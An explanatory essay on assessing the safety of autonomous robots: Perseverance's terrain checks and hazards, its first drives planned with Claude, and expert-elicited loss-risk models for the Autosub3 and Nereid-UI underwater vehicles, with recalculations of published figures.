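The safety test in step 4 is called Approximate Clearance Evaluation, or ACE. Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, explain that calculating exactly how the rover would settle on rough ground takes too long on its slow computer. ACE calculates the worst case instead. For each position along a path, it finds the lowest and highest ground that each wheel might touch. It uses these heights to calculate the greatest possible tilt, the most extreme suspension angles and the smallest gap under the rover's belly. If any of these is outside its limit, ACE rejects the path.

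In an invented example, the ground could put the left suspension joint 0 to 10 centimetres above a reference level and the right joint 20 to 30. Their heights then differ by 10 to 30 centimetres. If the joints are 2 metres apart, the body leans sideways by arcsin(0.10/2) to arcsin(0.30/2), or roughly 3 to 9 degrees. ACE compares the 9 degrees with the limit, even if the rover would actually lean by 5.

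ACE accepts false alarms to avoid missing hazards, because nobody can go to Mars to repair a rover. It is still less cautious than the software on earlier rovers, which in effect widened every obstacle by the rover's radius, so those rovers could not straddle even a rock that would have fitted comfortably under the body. ACE can approve such a path, which matters in a crater as rocky as Jezero.

Otsu and colleagues describe ACE's results as guaranteed to err on the safe side. Like the proof about the rover among the waste drums, this guarantee depends on the data. It holds only if the wheels stay within the heights the software allowed for, but a wheel may sink into soft ground that looked solid on the map.

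### Ground that looked easy

AutoNav measures the shape of the ground but cannot directly measure its firmness, so it rates loose sand and solid rock with the same slope as equally safe. The planners have to recognise the sand themselves and mark it. Spirit, an earlier NASA rover, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

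Perseverance had a milder version of this problem in autumn 2024, on a slope of 15 to 20 degrees called Summerland Trail. The team had judged it simple to cross because it was only moderately steep and looked much like ground that Perseverance and the older rover Curiosity had crossed. It proved far looser, and many drives ended early because the wheels slipped too much, even after the planners had raised the slip limits.

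Slip is the share of the wheels' motion that does not move the rover. If the wheels turn far enough to cover 10 metres but visual odometry measures only 4, the slip is (10 − 4)/10, or 60%. The rover can therefore detect loose ground only once it is driving on it. At Summerland Trail, the slip limits stopped the rover and gave the planners time to think. They noticed exposed rocks on the northern side of the hill and drove the rover across the slope, sometimes backwards, to reach them. The rover then got to the top.

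Researchers are trying to predict wheel slip from images. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving, matching pictures of the ground with how much the wheels slipped there. For each patch of ground, the model gives a middle estimate of slip and a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The patch's score is the middle estimate or the width of the range, whichever is larger, so an uncertain prediction can raise the score as much as high predicted slip. A patch with a middle estimate of 10% scores 10% if its range is 5% to 15%, but 60% if its range is 0% to 60%.

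The team combined these scores with ENav on a test rover on Earth. But Perseverance rarely slipped badly, partly because its planners avoided dangerous places, so the model had few examples of severe slip, the most important hazard for it to recognise. *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) avoids training on rover drives. It uses a general vision-language model, which relates images to text, to score ground against a written description of what is safe to drive on. Tests used a physical rover on Earth and simulated Mars and Moon rovers. Both methods still judge ground by how it looks, so they could misjudge places like Summerland Trail, which looked easy to drive on.

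### Rocks that stalled the steering

In August 2023, two of Perseverance's wheels jammed against rocks while the rover was preparing for or finishing a turn on the spot. The team concluded that the rocks were mostly buried and held fast underground, with only a small part showing. The planners study pictures of the surface and AutoNav measures its shape, so neither could detect how deep the rocks went.

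More stalls exposed a weakness in the rover. Some of its motors share a brake control channel, so when one wheel stalled, its brake could not close until the other motor on the channel had stopped. Meanwhile, the strain built up against the rock spun the stalled motor backwards, and the brake then closed while the motor was still moving too fast. This can damage both the motor and the brake, so the engineers allow each motor only five such events in the whole mission. One rear steering motor had three within 156 sols.

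The team halted driving while it looked for the cause. Verma and colleagues report that the engineers changed nine software settings so that a straining motor would come to a controlled stop before it stalled. The planners also ordered fewer turns on the spot and shorter drives in that terrain. But after the climb up Summerland Trail, the new settings caused steering faults on easy ground, so the engineers had to adjust them again.

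A stopping rule contributed to the danger here. The brakes were supposed to protect a stalled motor, but nobody had foreseen how they would behave when a hidden rock held one wheel while the wheel paired with it was still turning.

### How much of the distance Perseverance drives itself

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance reached 45.22 kilometres, the longest distance any vehicle has driven on another world. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover drove more than 90% of its distance "using AutoNav to evaluate the terrain", compared with about 5% for the twin rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

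Evaluating the terrain is not the same as choosing the path. Verma and colleagues break down the distance up to September 2024, here in rounded figures:

| Drive mode | Does software assess the terrain? | Who chooses the path? | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-navigation | Yes | Software, between waypoints | 75% |
| Guarded driving | Yes, and stops for hazards | Planners | 0.6% |
| Commanded path with position checks and mapping | Yes, but the rover ignores the result | Planners | 15% |
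| Commanded path with position checks only | No | Planners | 8% |
| Commanded path without either | No | Planners | 1% |

The team's figure of "over 90%" is the sum of the first three rows, about 91%. For about 15% of the distance, the software made a map that did not affect the drive, so the 75% in the first row is a better measure of self-navigation. That share had hardly changed by December 2025, when Maimone and colleagues counted 31.9 kilometres of self-navigation, or 75.3% of the total.

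Even the lower figure measures how often planners chose self-navigation and how far the rover got. It therefore depends on the route as well as the software, and is not a success rate. The share was 94.8% during the 2022 campaign, on a route picked to suit AutoNav, and zero during the two months of difficult terrain in 2024. The disengagement rates of self-driving cars have the same weakness.

### The first drives planned with generative AI

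On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints chosen by Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic. NASA reports in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* that the rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

JPL's engineers gave Claude orbital images, slope data and information from years of rover driving. The model identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a route from ten-metre segments. It then reviewed and revised the waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

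The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves. According to Anthropic, they made only minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images Claude had used, so the rover drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments.

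The two accounts do not quite agree. NASA says the route was made "without the input of human route planners" and from the same images and data that planners use. But people adjusted Claude's route after looking at ground-level images that Claude had not seen. They adjusted it because of sand, the kind of hazard that AutoNav also depends on people to mark.

Claude took over part of the planners' work, but people still decided whether to let the rover drive. AutoNav also helps the rover steer around obstacles between waypoints, so two successful drives are weak evidence of how often the model's routes would fail. A planner whose routes failed 30% of the time would still succeed twice in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The engineers estimated that using Claude would halve route-planning time, but this figure comes from the model's developer, and two drives could hardly confirm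 it.

In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) described NASA as still testing AI for route preparation. According to JPL's account of the distance record that October, AutoNav drives between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth".

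## How do experts put a number on the risk of letting a robot go?

Perseverance's planners don't estimate the probability of failure when they decide whether to drive. The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton (NOC) wanted such an estimate before it sent Autosub3, an AUV it had designed, under an Antarctic glacier in January 2009. It used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. NOC's director set the maximum acceptable risk of losing the vehicle, and the team compared its estimate with that limit.

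### Too few missions to count

On 16 February 2005, NOC lost Autosub2, the predecessor of Autosub3, under Antarctica's Fimbulisen ice shelf, the floating edge of a continental ice sheet. The vehicle was under 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres in from the shelf's edge. Griffiths and Trembanis report in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* that the inquiry into the loss recommended a risk management strategy for AUVs and a reliability analysis before each future campaign.

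The simplest estimate of risk is the share of past missions that ended in a loss. But Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, knew of only two AUVs that had tried to work under an ice shelf, and neither was Autosub3. One disappeared on its first such mission and the other, Autosub2, on its second. That makes two losses in three missions, or 67%, and one more success would have lowered the figure to 50%.

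Autosub3 had a longer record of its own. It ran 39 missions between July 2005 and spring 2007, and engineers logged 63 faults and incidents on 29 of them. But all these missions took place in open water, and the vehicle came back from every one. An AUV whose motor fails in open water can usually float up and report its position, but under an ice shelf a ship could almost never recover it. The record therefore showed how often things went wrong, but not how often the same faults would have led to the loss of the vehicle under ice.

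Griffiths and Trembanis call this a "trans-scientific" problem, a term they take from the physicist Alvin Weinberg. Such a problem can be stated in scientific terms, but in practice science alone cannot solve it.

### How much risk the owner accepts

First, the "responsible owner", the person accountable for the vehicle, sets an acceptable probability of loss. In this case the owner was NOC's director. Griffiths and Trembanis describe this as a purely financial calculation based on the vehicle's purchase and running costs, how much it has already been used, and the owner's appetite for risk. They don't list the value of the data, although an owner who badly wants the data may accept more risk.

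The rule for missions that nobody can supervise also limits the robot's probability of failing when it acts alone, which must be less than the value of the results divided by the loss from a failure. If the results are worth 100,000 and the loss is 1,000,000, the limit is 0.10.

The scientist in charge then lists the missions the research needs, and the engineers estimate the probability of losing the vehicle on them. If the estimate is below the limit, the missions can go ahead. Otherwise the scientist and engineers look for ways to reduce the risk, and drop some missions if they cannot reduce it enough. NOC divided the assessor's work among the director, the engineers and the experts who judged the faults.

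### Eight experts and 63 faults

Gwyn Griffiths, an AUV specialist at NOC, had judged the consequences of earlier Autosub faults himself. Critics objected that he was too close to the team that built the vehicles. For Autosub3, he and his colleagues recruited experts from outside NOC, mainly at a conference on underwater robots in New Hampshire in August 2007. Ten took part, and the risk model uses the answers of the eight who completed the most direct version of the questionnaire. They came from universities, research laboratories, the military and industry, and had between 1.5 and 20 years' experience with AUVs.

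The eight experts read a short description of each of the 63 faults and estimated the probability of losing the vehicle if that fault happened in each of four environments: open water, coastal water, sea ice and an ice shelf. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The experts gave 1,863 of the 2,016 possible answers. In trials with graduate students, the questionnaire took three to four hours.

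The researchers gave the experts loss records for other vehicles to compare their answers with. One manufacturer had built about 150 AUVs and apparently lost none, whereas the developers of Seaglider, an underwater glider, had lost eight of their first ten. These records differ so much that one type of vehicle's losses are a poor guide to another's.

Autosub3's record showed how often faults occurred, so nobody asked the experts to estimate this. That is reasonable, because someone who knows AUVs can work out what a jammed propeller would mean under ice but would struggle to guess how often Autosub3's propeller jams. However, relying on the record assumes that the vehicle would suffer the same faults under ice as in open water, where it could not have hit the underside of an ice shelf.

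A fault on mission 385 illustrates how the team combined the answers. Autosub3 headed off out of control, which turned out to be a side effect of removing one of its acoustic instruments. One expert put the probability of loss in open water at 0.8, but with a confidence of only 2. Another answered 0.3 with a confidence of 5. The team multiplied each answer by its confidence, added up the results and divided by the total confidence:

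(0.8 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.228) / 30 = 0.11

The other six experts together contribute the 0.228. This weighted average is called a linear opinion pool. The team also tried a logarithmic pool, which multiplies the answers together and gives 0.014 for the same fault. But with that method, a single answer of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other experts think. In open water, this would have made the risk from 35 of the 63 faults zero, so the team chose the linear pool.

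The linear pool for the mission 385 fault, which averages all the experts' probabilities, rises from 0.11 to 0.75 under an ice shelf. Some experts gave mostly low probabilities and others gave many high ones, so the team built an optimistic model from the first group and a pessimistic model from the second, and based its final estimates on these instead of the overall average. For the ice shelf, the optimistic model uses only two experts and gives a risk of 0.65 from the mission 385 fault, while the pessimistic model uses the other six and gives 0.78.

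### From faults to a survival curve

A list of dangerous faults does not yet give the risk of a 60-kilometre mission. For that, the team adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how many patients will still be alive after a given time. It normally needs to know whether each patient died. Autosub3 had survived all its faults, so Brito and colleagues let each fault count as a fraction of a death, equal to the probability that it would have led to a loss:

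S(r) = product of (1 − P(e_i)/n_i), over all events with r_i < r

- **r** is a distance in kilometres, and **S(r)** is the estimated probability that the vehicle survives a mission of that length.
- **e_i** is an event, meaning either a fault or a mission that had no faults.
- **r_i** is the distance recorded for that event.
- **P(e_i)** is the pooled probability that the fault leads to a loss. It is zero for a mission without faults.
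- **n_i** is the number of events recorded at distance r_i or farther.

The 63 faults and 10 fault-free missions make 73 events. The mission 385 fault has a distance of 15.2 kilometres. There are 31 events at shorter distances, which leaves n_i = 42. With the optimistic value for the ice shelf, the factor is

1 − 0.65/42 = 0.985.

This one fault therefore lowers the estimated chance of surviving every longer mission by about 1.5%. Multiplying all the factors up to 60 kilometres gives S(60) = 0.912, so in the optimistic model a 60-kilometre mission under the ice shelf has an 8.8% chance of ending in a loss.

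Faults at long distances have a larger effect on the curve because fewer events remain. Only ten events, all from two missions, have a distance of 274 kilometres or more. One is a flooded actuator (here, a motor that moves a tail fin), with an optimistic probability of 0.89. Its factor would be about 1 − 0.89/10 = 0.91. The far end of the curve therefore depends heavily on those two missions.

Counting events instead of missions also affects the estimate. Mission 404 had seven faults, so it counts seven times in n_i, as if seven vehicles had each had one fault. There is a good case for counting missions, because a vehicle has to survive every fault on the same trip. Sixteen missions reached 15.2 kilometres, so the factor for the mission 385 fault would be 1 − 0.65/16 = 0.959. Recalculating the whole optimistic curve this way, with faults on the same mission treated as independent, raises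 the chance of loss over 60 kilometres from 9% to about 19%. Brito and colleagues do not make this comparison.

Brito, Griffiths and Challenor published the method in a 2010 journal paper, *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, which includes formulas for the estimator's variance and confidence limits.

### The first estimates for Pine Island Glacier

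The 2009 campaign was to investigate how warm deep water gets under Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica and melts it from below. Adrian Jenkins of the British Antarctic Survey, who led the research, asked for at least three 60-kilometre missions in open water and three more under the ice shelf. Ideally, he also wanted three 120-kilometre missions under the shelf. If sea ice blocked the approach, Autosub3 would also have to pass under about 30 kilometres of it in each direction.

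The director set a limit for each of the four possibilities. In the table, the lower estimate in each range is optimistic and the higher is pessimistic.

| Mission set | Accepted risk of loss | Griffiths's own estimate | Estimate from outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 0.10 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.26–0.56 |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 0.17 | 0.44–0.64 | 0.40–0.81 |
| Desirable, no sea ice | 0.20 | 0.54–0.80 | 0.53–0.86 |
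| Desirable, with sea ice | 0.23 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.64–0.96 |

The 0.26 in the first row comes from the survival curve. The optimistic chance of surviving 60 kilometres is 0.912 under the ice shelf and 0.994 in open water. The chance of surviving three missions of each kind is therefore 0.912³ × 0.994³ = 0.745, which leaves a 0.255 chance of losing the vehicle during the six missions.

Every estimate was well over its limit. Even the optimistic experts put the risk of the easiest set at more than two and a half times what the director would accept. NOC had to either reduce the risk or give up the missions.

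### A redesigned part and a monitored start

The first remedy was to redesign the actuator that had flooded on mission 402. The engineers were confident that they had understood and removed the fault, so they deleted mission 402's faults from the data. Deleting them is reasonable if the new part works, but a new part can introduce new faults. On mission 415, Autosub3 had used a new rudder actuator design for the first time. The actuator overheated and seized, and the vehicle spent most of the mission going in circles.

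The second remedy was to run Autosub3 for a monitored distance before each mission under the ice, in water where the ship could still recover it. If a fault appeared there, the team would lose time but probably not the vehicle.

A vehicle that completes this run is more likely to survive the rest of the mission, because many faults show up early. A badly crimped connector or a wrong setting may stop a mission within a few kilometres. In the optimistic curve for the ice shelf, the chance of survival falls to about 0.90 after the first 30 kilometres and to 0.88 after another 70. A vehicle that has already covered the first 30 therefore has a roughly 98% chance (0.88/0.90) of surviving the next 70.

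The monitored run would be useless if faults occurred at a constant rate, because a vehicle that had just run 30 kilometres without trouble would be as likely to fail in the next kilometre as one just launched.

To calculate how long the run should be, the team needed a smooth curve. The Kaplan–Meier curve is a staircase, and between two steps it wrongly suggests that extra monitoring makes no difference. The team replaced it with a Weibull curve:

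S(r) = exp(−(r/scale)^shape)

The scale is the distance at which the chance of survival has fallen to 37%. The risk per kilometre is constant if the shape is 1 and falls as the mission goes on if the shape is below 1, as it was in every curve fitted to Autosub3. To fit the curve, the team made 1,000 copies of each fault and divided them into losses and survivals according to the experts' judgement, so a fault with a 0.65 probability of loss became 650 losses and 350 survivals.

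The chance that a vehicle that has already reached distance y will survive to distance x is S(x)/S(y). Brito and colleagues used this formula to find that monitored distances of 28, 33, 43 and 48 kilometres would reduce the risk for the four mission sets to 0.10, 0.17, 0.20 and 0.23. These risks match the director's limits because the team looked for the shortest distance that would meet each one. Monitoring the easiest set for 48 kilometres would have cut its risk to below 4%, but would have used more ship time than the limit required.

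These figures come from the optimistic model only. The pessimistic group's original curve has a scale of 522 and a shape of 0.565. With 28 kilometres of monitoring, it gives a risk of about 27% for the three shorter ice-shelf missions, without allowing for the redesigned actuator. The calculation also assumed that Autosub3 would complete some successful runs before it went under the shelf, and included in advance the extra reliability those runs would demonstrate. The plan met the director's limits only under the optimistic view of the faults.

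### The collision on mission 431

Autosub3 is 6.7 metres long and weighs 3.6 tonnes. When it arrived in Pine Island Bay on the American research ship *Nathaniel B. Palmer*, there was no sea ice in front of the glacier, which was unusual. The team decided to carry out the minimum set of missions first and then the rest of the desirable set.

After a test run, the vehicle made three successful trips under the ice shelf, each going 30 kilometres in and 30 kilometres out. Brito and Griffiths describe the fourth trip, mission 431, in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*. The vehicle was meant to go 60 kilometres in, but about 55 kilometres from the edge, its collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice. It aborted the mission, turned back and reached the meeting point in open water with damage to its nose, the plumbing on a water sensor and a connector.

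The same mission had also found a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed, running across the cavity under the glacier. The ridge was important for understanding how warm water reaches the ice, and Jenkins asked for two more missions to study it. The engineers could easily replace the broken parts, but NOC had already lost one vehicle under an ice shelf and nearly lost another.

There was no time to send the faults to the outside experts, so three experts from NOC judged them. They estimated the probability of a loss at 0.58 for a collision like this and 0.01 for a minor fault from mission 429. The team added these estimates to the model and fitted a new Weibull curve with a scale of 3,055 kilometres and a shape of 0.5716. Assuming 100 kilometres under the ice and a monitored distance of 48 kilometres, the team used the curve to estimate a risk of about 5% for each of the two missions and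 9% for the pair. The director authorised both missions.

NOC first sent Autosub3 on a 27-kilometre test run, which went without a fault. On mission 433 the vehicle again travelled 55 kilometres under the ice, and on mission 434 it travelled 45 kilometres in and then explored to either side. Both missions succeeded. By the end of the campaign, Autosub3 had covered 510 kilometres under the ice shelf.

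### Does the 5% hold up?

The published figure can be reproduced from the curve:

- S(100) = exp(−(100/3055)^0.5716) = 0.868
- S(48) = exp(−(48/3055)^0.5716) = 0.911
- S(100)/S(48) = 0.953

This leaves a 4.7% chance of loss on one mission and about 9% on two. But the calculation counts the 48 monitored kilometres as part of the 100, so only 52 kilometres remain after monitoring ends. If the vehicle runs 48 kilometres in open water and then 100 under the ice, it travels 148 kilometres in total. The chance of survival under the ice is then S(148)/S(48) = 0.838/0.911 = 0.92, and the risk of loss is 8% for one mission and 15% for two. Brito and Griffiths do not give these higher figures, which come from putting the longer distance into their curve.

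When NOC planned the campaign, it counted the monitored kilometres as part of the mission's total distance. An annex to the 2008 report gives a risk of 0.0364 for a 60-kilometre mission with 25 kilometres monitored, which equals 1 − S(60)/S(25) for the curve used there. Yet the text of the same report says that the vehicle should cover the monitored distance before it dives under the shelf. The example with 30 monitored kilometres followed by 70 under the ice also adds the two distances.

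The higher figures fit the description of the missions better. Autosub3 travelled a total of 157 kilometres on mission 433 and 167 on mission 434, which are closer to 148 than to 100, although some of that distance was through open water on the way back.

The difference could have changed a decision. A combined risk of 15% for two missions is below the 20% that the director had accepted for the whole desirable set, but above the 10% for the minimum set. The difference matters more for the original plan for the minimum set. If its 28 monitored kilometres come before the 60 under the ice, the three ice-shelf missions alone carry a risk of about 15%, which is 1.5 times the director's limit for all six missions.

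The collision had little effect on the estimate. Before the campaign, NOC had fitted one version of the curve that allowed for its 2008 sea trials. With the same distances of 100 and 48 kilometres, that version gives a risk of 4.6%, against 4.7% after the collision. The collision was one event among more than 70, and the missions that had gone well lowered the estimate. It also happened on a mission of 183 kilometres, so it would not enter the product in the Kaplan–Meier formula for a 148-kilometre mission.

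The model treated Autosub3's collision with the ice shelf as one more fault at a certain distance, much like a faulty motor in the Irish Sea. An experienced operator would probably give it more weight, because it was the only such collision in the record and the next two missions were to go under the same ice shelf.

The team responded to the collision in ways the estimate left out. For the first extra mission, Jenkins asked that the vehicle stay away from the place where the glacier meets the seabed. It was to turn at a fixed point, or earlier if the gap between ice and seabed became too narrow. These changes presumably made the mission safer, but nobody quantified their effect.

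Brito and Griffiths argue that a risk estimate can support going ahead as well as stopping. Without an estimate, the team might well have gone home after the collision. However, the vehicle's safe return does little to confirm the estimate, because two successes were likely whether the true risk was 9% or 15%.

### Other ice and other ships

The eight experts judged faults in four fixed environments. For sea ice, they had to imagine first-year ice 0.3 to 2 metres thick, with occasional icebergs and a ship that could break 2 metres of ice at 2 knots. A different ship or thicker ice would change the risk, and asking the experts again about every combination would take too long.

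Brito and Griffiths (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for predicting risk of autonomous underwater vehicle loss*, adjust the experts' original judgements with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. In the network for sea ice, the thickness of the ice and the share of the sea it covers affect how much the ice endangers the AUV and how well a particular ship can move through it to recover the AUV. The network combines these two effects with the experts' original answer for a fault to give a new probability that the fault leads to a loss.

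In a hypothetical example, a fault leaves an AUV drifting under sea ice. There is a 70% chance that the ice is moderate, in which case the ship would fail to recover the vehicle 10% of the time, and a 30% chance that the ice is heavy, in which case the ship would fail 40% of the time. The probability of losing the AUV is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.19. For the same AUV and fault, a stronger icebreaker that halved both failure rates would reduce the probability of loss to 0.095.

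The new probability replaces P(e_i) in the survival formula, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. An earlier version of the method adjusted the overall distribution of risk without tracking individual faults, so a fault could change from critical to harmless for no good reason.

The experts' answers for open water and the ice shelf also help set the limits of the adjustment. Under a thin film of ice, the risk should be close to that in open water, whichever ship is there. Under thick ice that has survived several summers, the risk should approach that under an ice shelf and depend strongly on the ship.

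The authors outline similar networks for other places. On a long survey of a mid-ocean ridge, the causes would include the distance to base, the availability of a ship and the roughness of the seabed. Near the coast, they would include currents, kelp and surface traffic. But the 2016 paper warns that the original judgements have to come from a situation reasonably close to the new one. Experts still have to fill in the network's tables, though the network reduces the number of questions they have to answer.

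This extension still assesses a mission before it starts, but the surroundings may change during a long voyage. *Dynamic Risk Analysis of Operation of the Autonomous Underwater Vehicle (AUV)* uses a Bayesian method to include changes in the operating environment in the risk estimate.

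## How reliable are the experts' judgements?

The risk estimates for Autosub3 came from eight experts who judged the same 63 faults, and these experts disagreed widely. Brito and Griffiths list the average probability of loss that each expert gave in each environment. The lowest and highest averages were:

| Environment | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.002 | 0.072 |
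| Coastal water | 0.003 | 0.098 |
| Sea ice | 0.017 | 0.282 |
| Ice shelf | 0.071 | 0.393 |

One expert expected an average fault under an ice shelf to lead to the loss of NOC's vehicle about 7% of the time, and another expected 39%. Their estimates for open water differ by an even larger ratio, but both are small, so the disagreement matters less to a decision.

Years of experience do not explain the gap between the experts' averages. The two lowest averages for the ice shelf came from people with 8 and 11 years' experience, and the two highest from people with 9 and 15. Temperament can't be the whole explanation either, because the expert with the highest average for the ice shelf had the second lowest for open water.

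This makes it hard to sort the experts into optimists and pessimists. For the ice shelf, Brito and colleagues call the two experts who averaged 0.071 and 0.072 the optimists. But for the risk model, Brito and Griffiths list the second as a pessimist and an expert who averaged 0.203 as an optimist instead. NOC planned the 2009 campaign with the optimistic model, so swapping one person could have changed how far Autosub3 had to run under observation before each mission.

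### A beach or rocks

Some experts disagreed because they pictured different shorelines. *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) describes their answers about a network failure near the coast. Some assumed that the vehicle would run aground on a beach, where the team could collect it, while others assumed that it would hit rocks. The questionnaire had described the bay's depth, currents and shipping, but not its shoreline.

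In an invented example, two experts agree that this fault would destroy the vehicle 5% of the time off a sandy shore and 60% of the time off a rocky one. The expert who pictures a sandy shore answers 5%, and the one who pictures a rocky shore answers 60%. Their average is 32.5%. But if 70% of the shore is sand and the rest is rock, both should accept 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%.

Brito and Chang accept that the questionnaire could have specified a sandy beach or a rocky shore. They find the omission understandable, because coastlines vary and currents and tides can carry an AUV anywhere from a few hundred metres to a few kilometres. The questionnaire could also have asked for separate probabilities for sand and rock, to be combined afterwards.

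Brito and colleagues found more misunderstandings when they read the experts' written reasons. Before one mission, engineers found and fixed a loose rudder while Autosub3 was still on deck. Six experts put the risk below 0.01. The other two gave much higher figures because they assumed that nobody had found the fault, or that it was found only during a mission. The researchers recommended 16 corrections to the experts' judgements, 15 because of misunderstood assumptions and one because of a bias.

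Clearer questions would therefore have removed only some of the disagreement. On another mission, the ship lost contact with Autosub3 at a depth of 1,180 metres, and the vehicle surfaced unexpectedly. Most experts thought this would be a low risk under sea ice, but two put the chance of losing the vehicle above 0.5. Brito and colleagues recommended no correction because they thought the experts differed only in how optimistic they were about the same facts.

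### Anchoring and availability

Brito and colleagues suspected anchoring, a bias in which people stay too close to the number they started from. One expert wrote that a slight oscillation in depth would not stop the team from locating the vehicle, which implies a small risk, but his figure for coastal water was high. The researchers believed he had stayed too close to his figure for open water.

Another expert based several answers on a graph from Griffiths's earlier work on the Autosub vehicles. His answers therefore partly reflected Griffiths's own opinion, which the outside panel was meant to replace.

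Availability is the tendency to judge an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind. One expert called a runaway AUV "a dire situation" and added that it had happened to his own team in Monterey Bay. That experience is evidence, but he probably remembered it better than many uneventful missions.

The researchers also told the experts that operators had lost both AUVs that had ever attempted missions under an ice shelf. This was true and relevant, but it was also memorable, so it could have raised every answer, and the answers don't show by how much.

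People can correct such biases if they find out how their predictions turn out. *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments* (Brito and Dawson, 2020) cites a rule that experts should be people who regularly make the kind of judgement in question and normally learn whether they were right. Few AUV specialists normally learn whether their judgements about losses under ice were right. Losses are rare, and when one happens, the best evidence of its cause stays under the ice with the vehicle.

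### Sixteen dives by Nereid-UI

Calibration is how closely an assessor's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated assessor gives a 10% chance of failure on 100 occasions, about ten should end in failure. No AUV has run enough missions under ice to check this thoroughly, but Brito and Chang attempted a small check with a vehicle called Nereid-UI.

Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, an American research centre, designed the vehicle Nereid-UI to explore beneath ice, autonomously or with a pilot controlling it through a thin optical fibre. In June 2012, before it had any operating record, five experts met to judge its design. They gave a lower bound, a middle estimate and an upper bound for the probability of each of 113 ways it could fail while travelling under ice. Brito and Chang combined the answers with a fault tree, a diagram of how individual failures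 lead to the loss of the vehicle.

The experts were sorted into optimists and pessimists separately for each failure. For the thrusters, three experts averaged 0.0023 and the other two averaged 0.265, more than a hundred times as much. One of those two pessimists counted as an optimist about the depth sensor. The optimistic model therefore combines the low answers to every question and the pessimistic model the high ones, so the models can be more extreme than any one of the five experts. For a 20-hour transit under ice, the middle estimate of the risk of loss was 0.55 in the optimistic model and 0.91 in the pessimistic one.

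Nereid-UI then made 16 dives between July 2014 and October 2016, and Brito and Chang count 15 of them as successes. They compared this record with the two models in four steps:

1. They converted the estimates from 20 hours to 5, a common length for the dives. With a constant failure rate, the chance of surviving a quarter of the time is the fourth root of the chance of surviving all of it. This gives 0.45^(1/4) = 0.82 for the optimists and 0.09^(1/4) = 0.55 for the pessimists.
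2. They calculated the most likely number of successes in 16 dives, which is 13 for the optimists and 9 for the pessimists.
3. They calculated that a vehicle with a 15/16 chance of success on each dive has a 0.38 chance of succeeding exactly 15 times. They multiplied 0.38 by 16 and entered the result, 6, as the number of successes in the real dives.
4. They used a chi-square test, which measures how far observed counts are from expected ones, to compare 6 successes with 13 and with 9.

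The pessimists appeared to have done better, since 6 is closer to 9 than to 13. Brito and Chang conclude that using pessimistic estimates is "imperative" for early missions in an extreme environment.

### What the dives support

The third step is a mistake. The 0.38 is the chance of one particular result, and multiplying it by 16 does not produce a number of successful dives. That number was 15. Putting 15 into the same test reverses the outcome:

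| Model | Expected successes | Chi-square with 6 successes | Chi-square with 15 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 13 | 20.1 | 1.6 |
| Pessimists | 9 | 2.3 | 9.1 |

A value above 3.84 means that chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 5% of the time. With the correct count, the record is compatible with the optimistic model and clearly conflicts with the pessimistic one. This agrees with Brito and Chang's own probabilities for exactly 15 successes in 16 dives, which are 0.145 under the optimists' model and 0.0009 under the pessimists'.

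Nereid-UI appears to have survived even its one unsuccessful dive. The team aborted dive 13 because of a software configuration error, and the vehicle later made three more dives. Brito and Chang define a failure in their conference slides as the loss of the vehicle, and by that definition all 16 dives succeeded.

The dives also varied from half an hour to nearly 12 hours, so treating each as a 5-hour trial is crude. It is simpler to use the total time, which was about 55 hours. The optimists' estimate implies a mean time to failure of 25.1 hours and the pessimists' 8.3. With a constant failure rate, the chance of surviving all 55 hours is exp(−55 / mean time to failure):

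- Optimists: exp(−55/25.1) = 0.11
- Pessimists: exp(−55/8.3) = 0.001

Nereid-UI's survival was therefore rather unlikely by the optimists' estimates and extremely unlikely by the pessimists'. Even the pessimists' lower bound, a 0.81 risk of loss over 20 hours, implies only about a 1% chance of the vehicle surviving as long as it did. Both groups may have overestimated the risk.

However, the estimates were for travel under ice, and not every dive was under ice. Four dives were half-hour tests of launch and recovery. Brito and Chang give the length of each dive but not the time spent under ice, which is the only time that tests the estimates directly. The pessimists' model gave Nereid-UI a 5% chance of surviving 25 hours under ice. If it spent much less than 25 of its 55 hours there, the dives can't rule that model out.

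The vehicle's builders also had two years between the workshop and the first dive, and may have fixed weaknesses that the experts had pointed out. A high estimate of the risk could therefore have been right for the 2012 design, even if it was too high for the vehicle that dived in 2014. One vehicle's survival isn't enough to show whether optimists are generally more accurate, but it doesn't support the advice to prefer pessimists.

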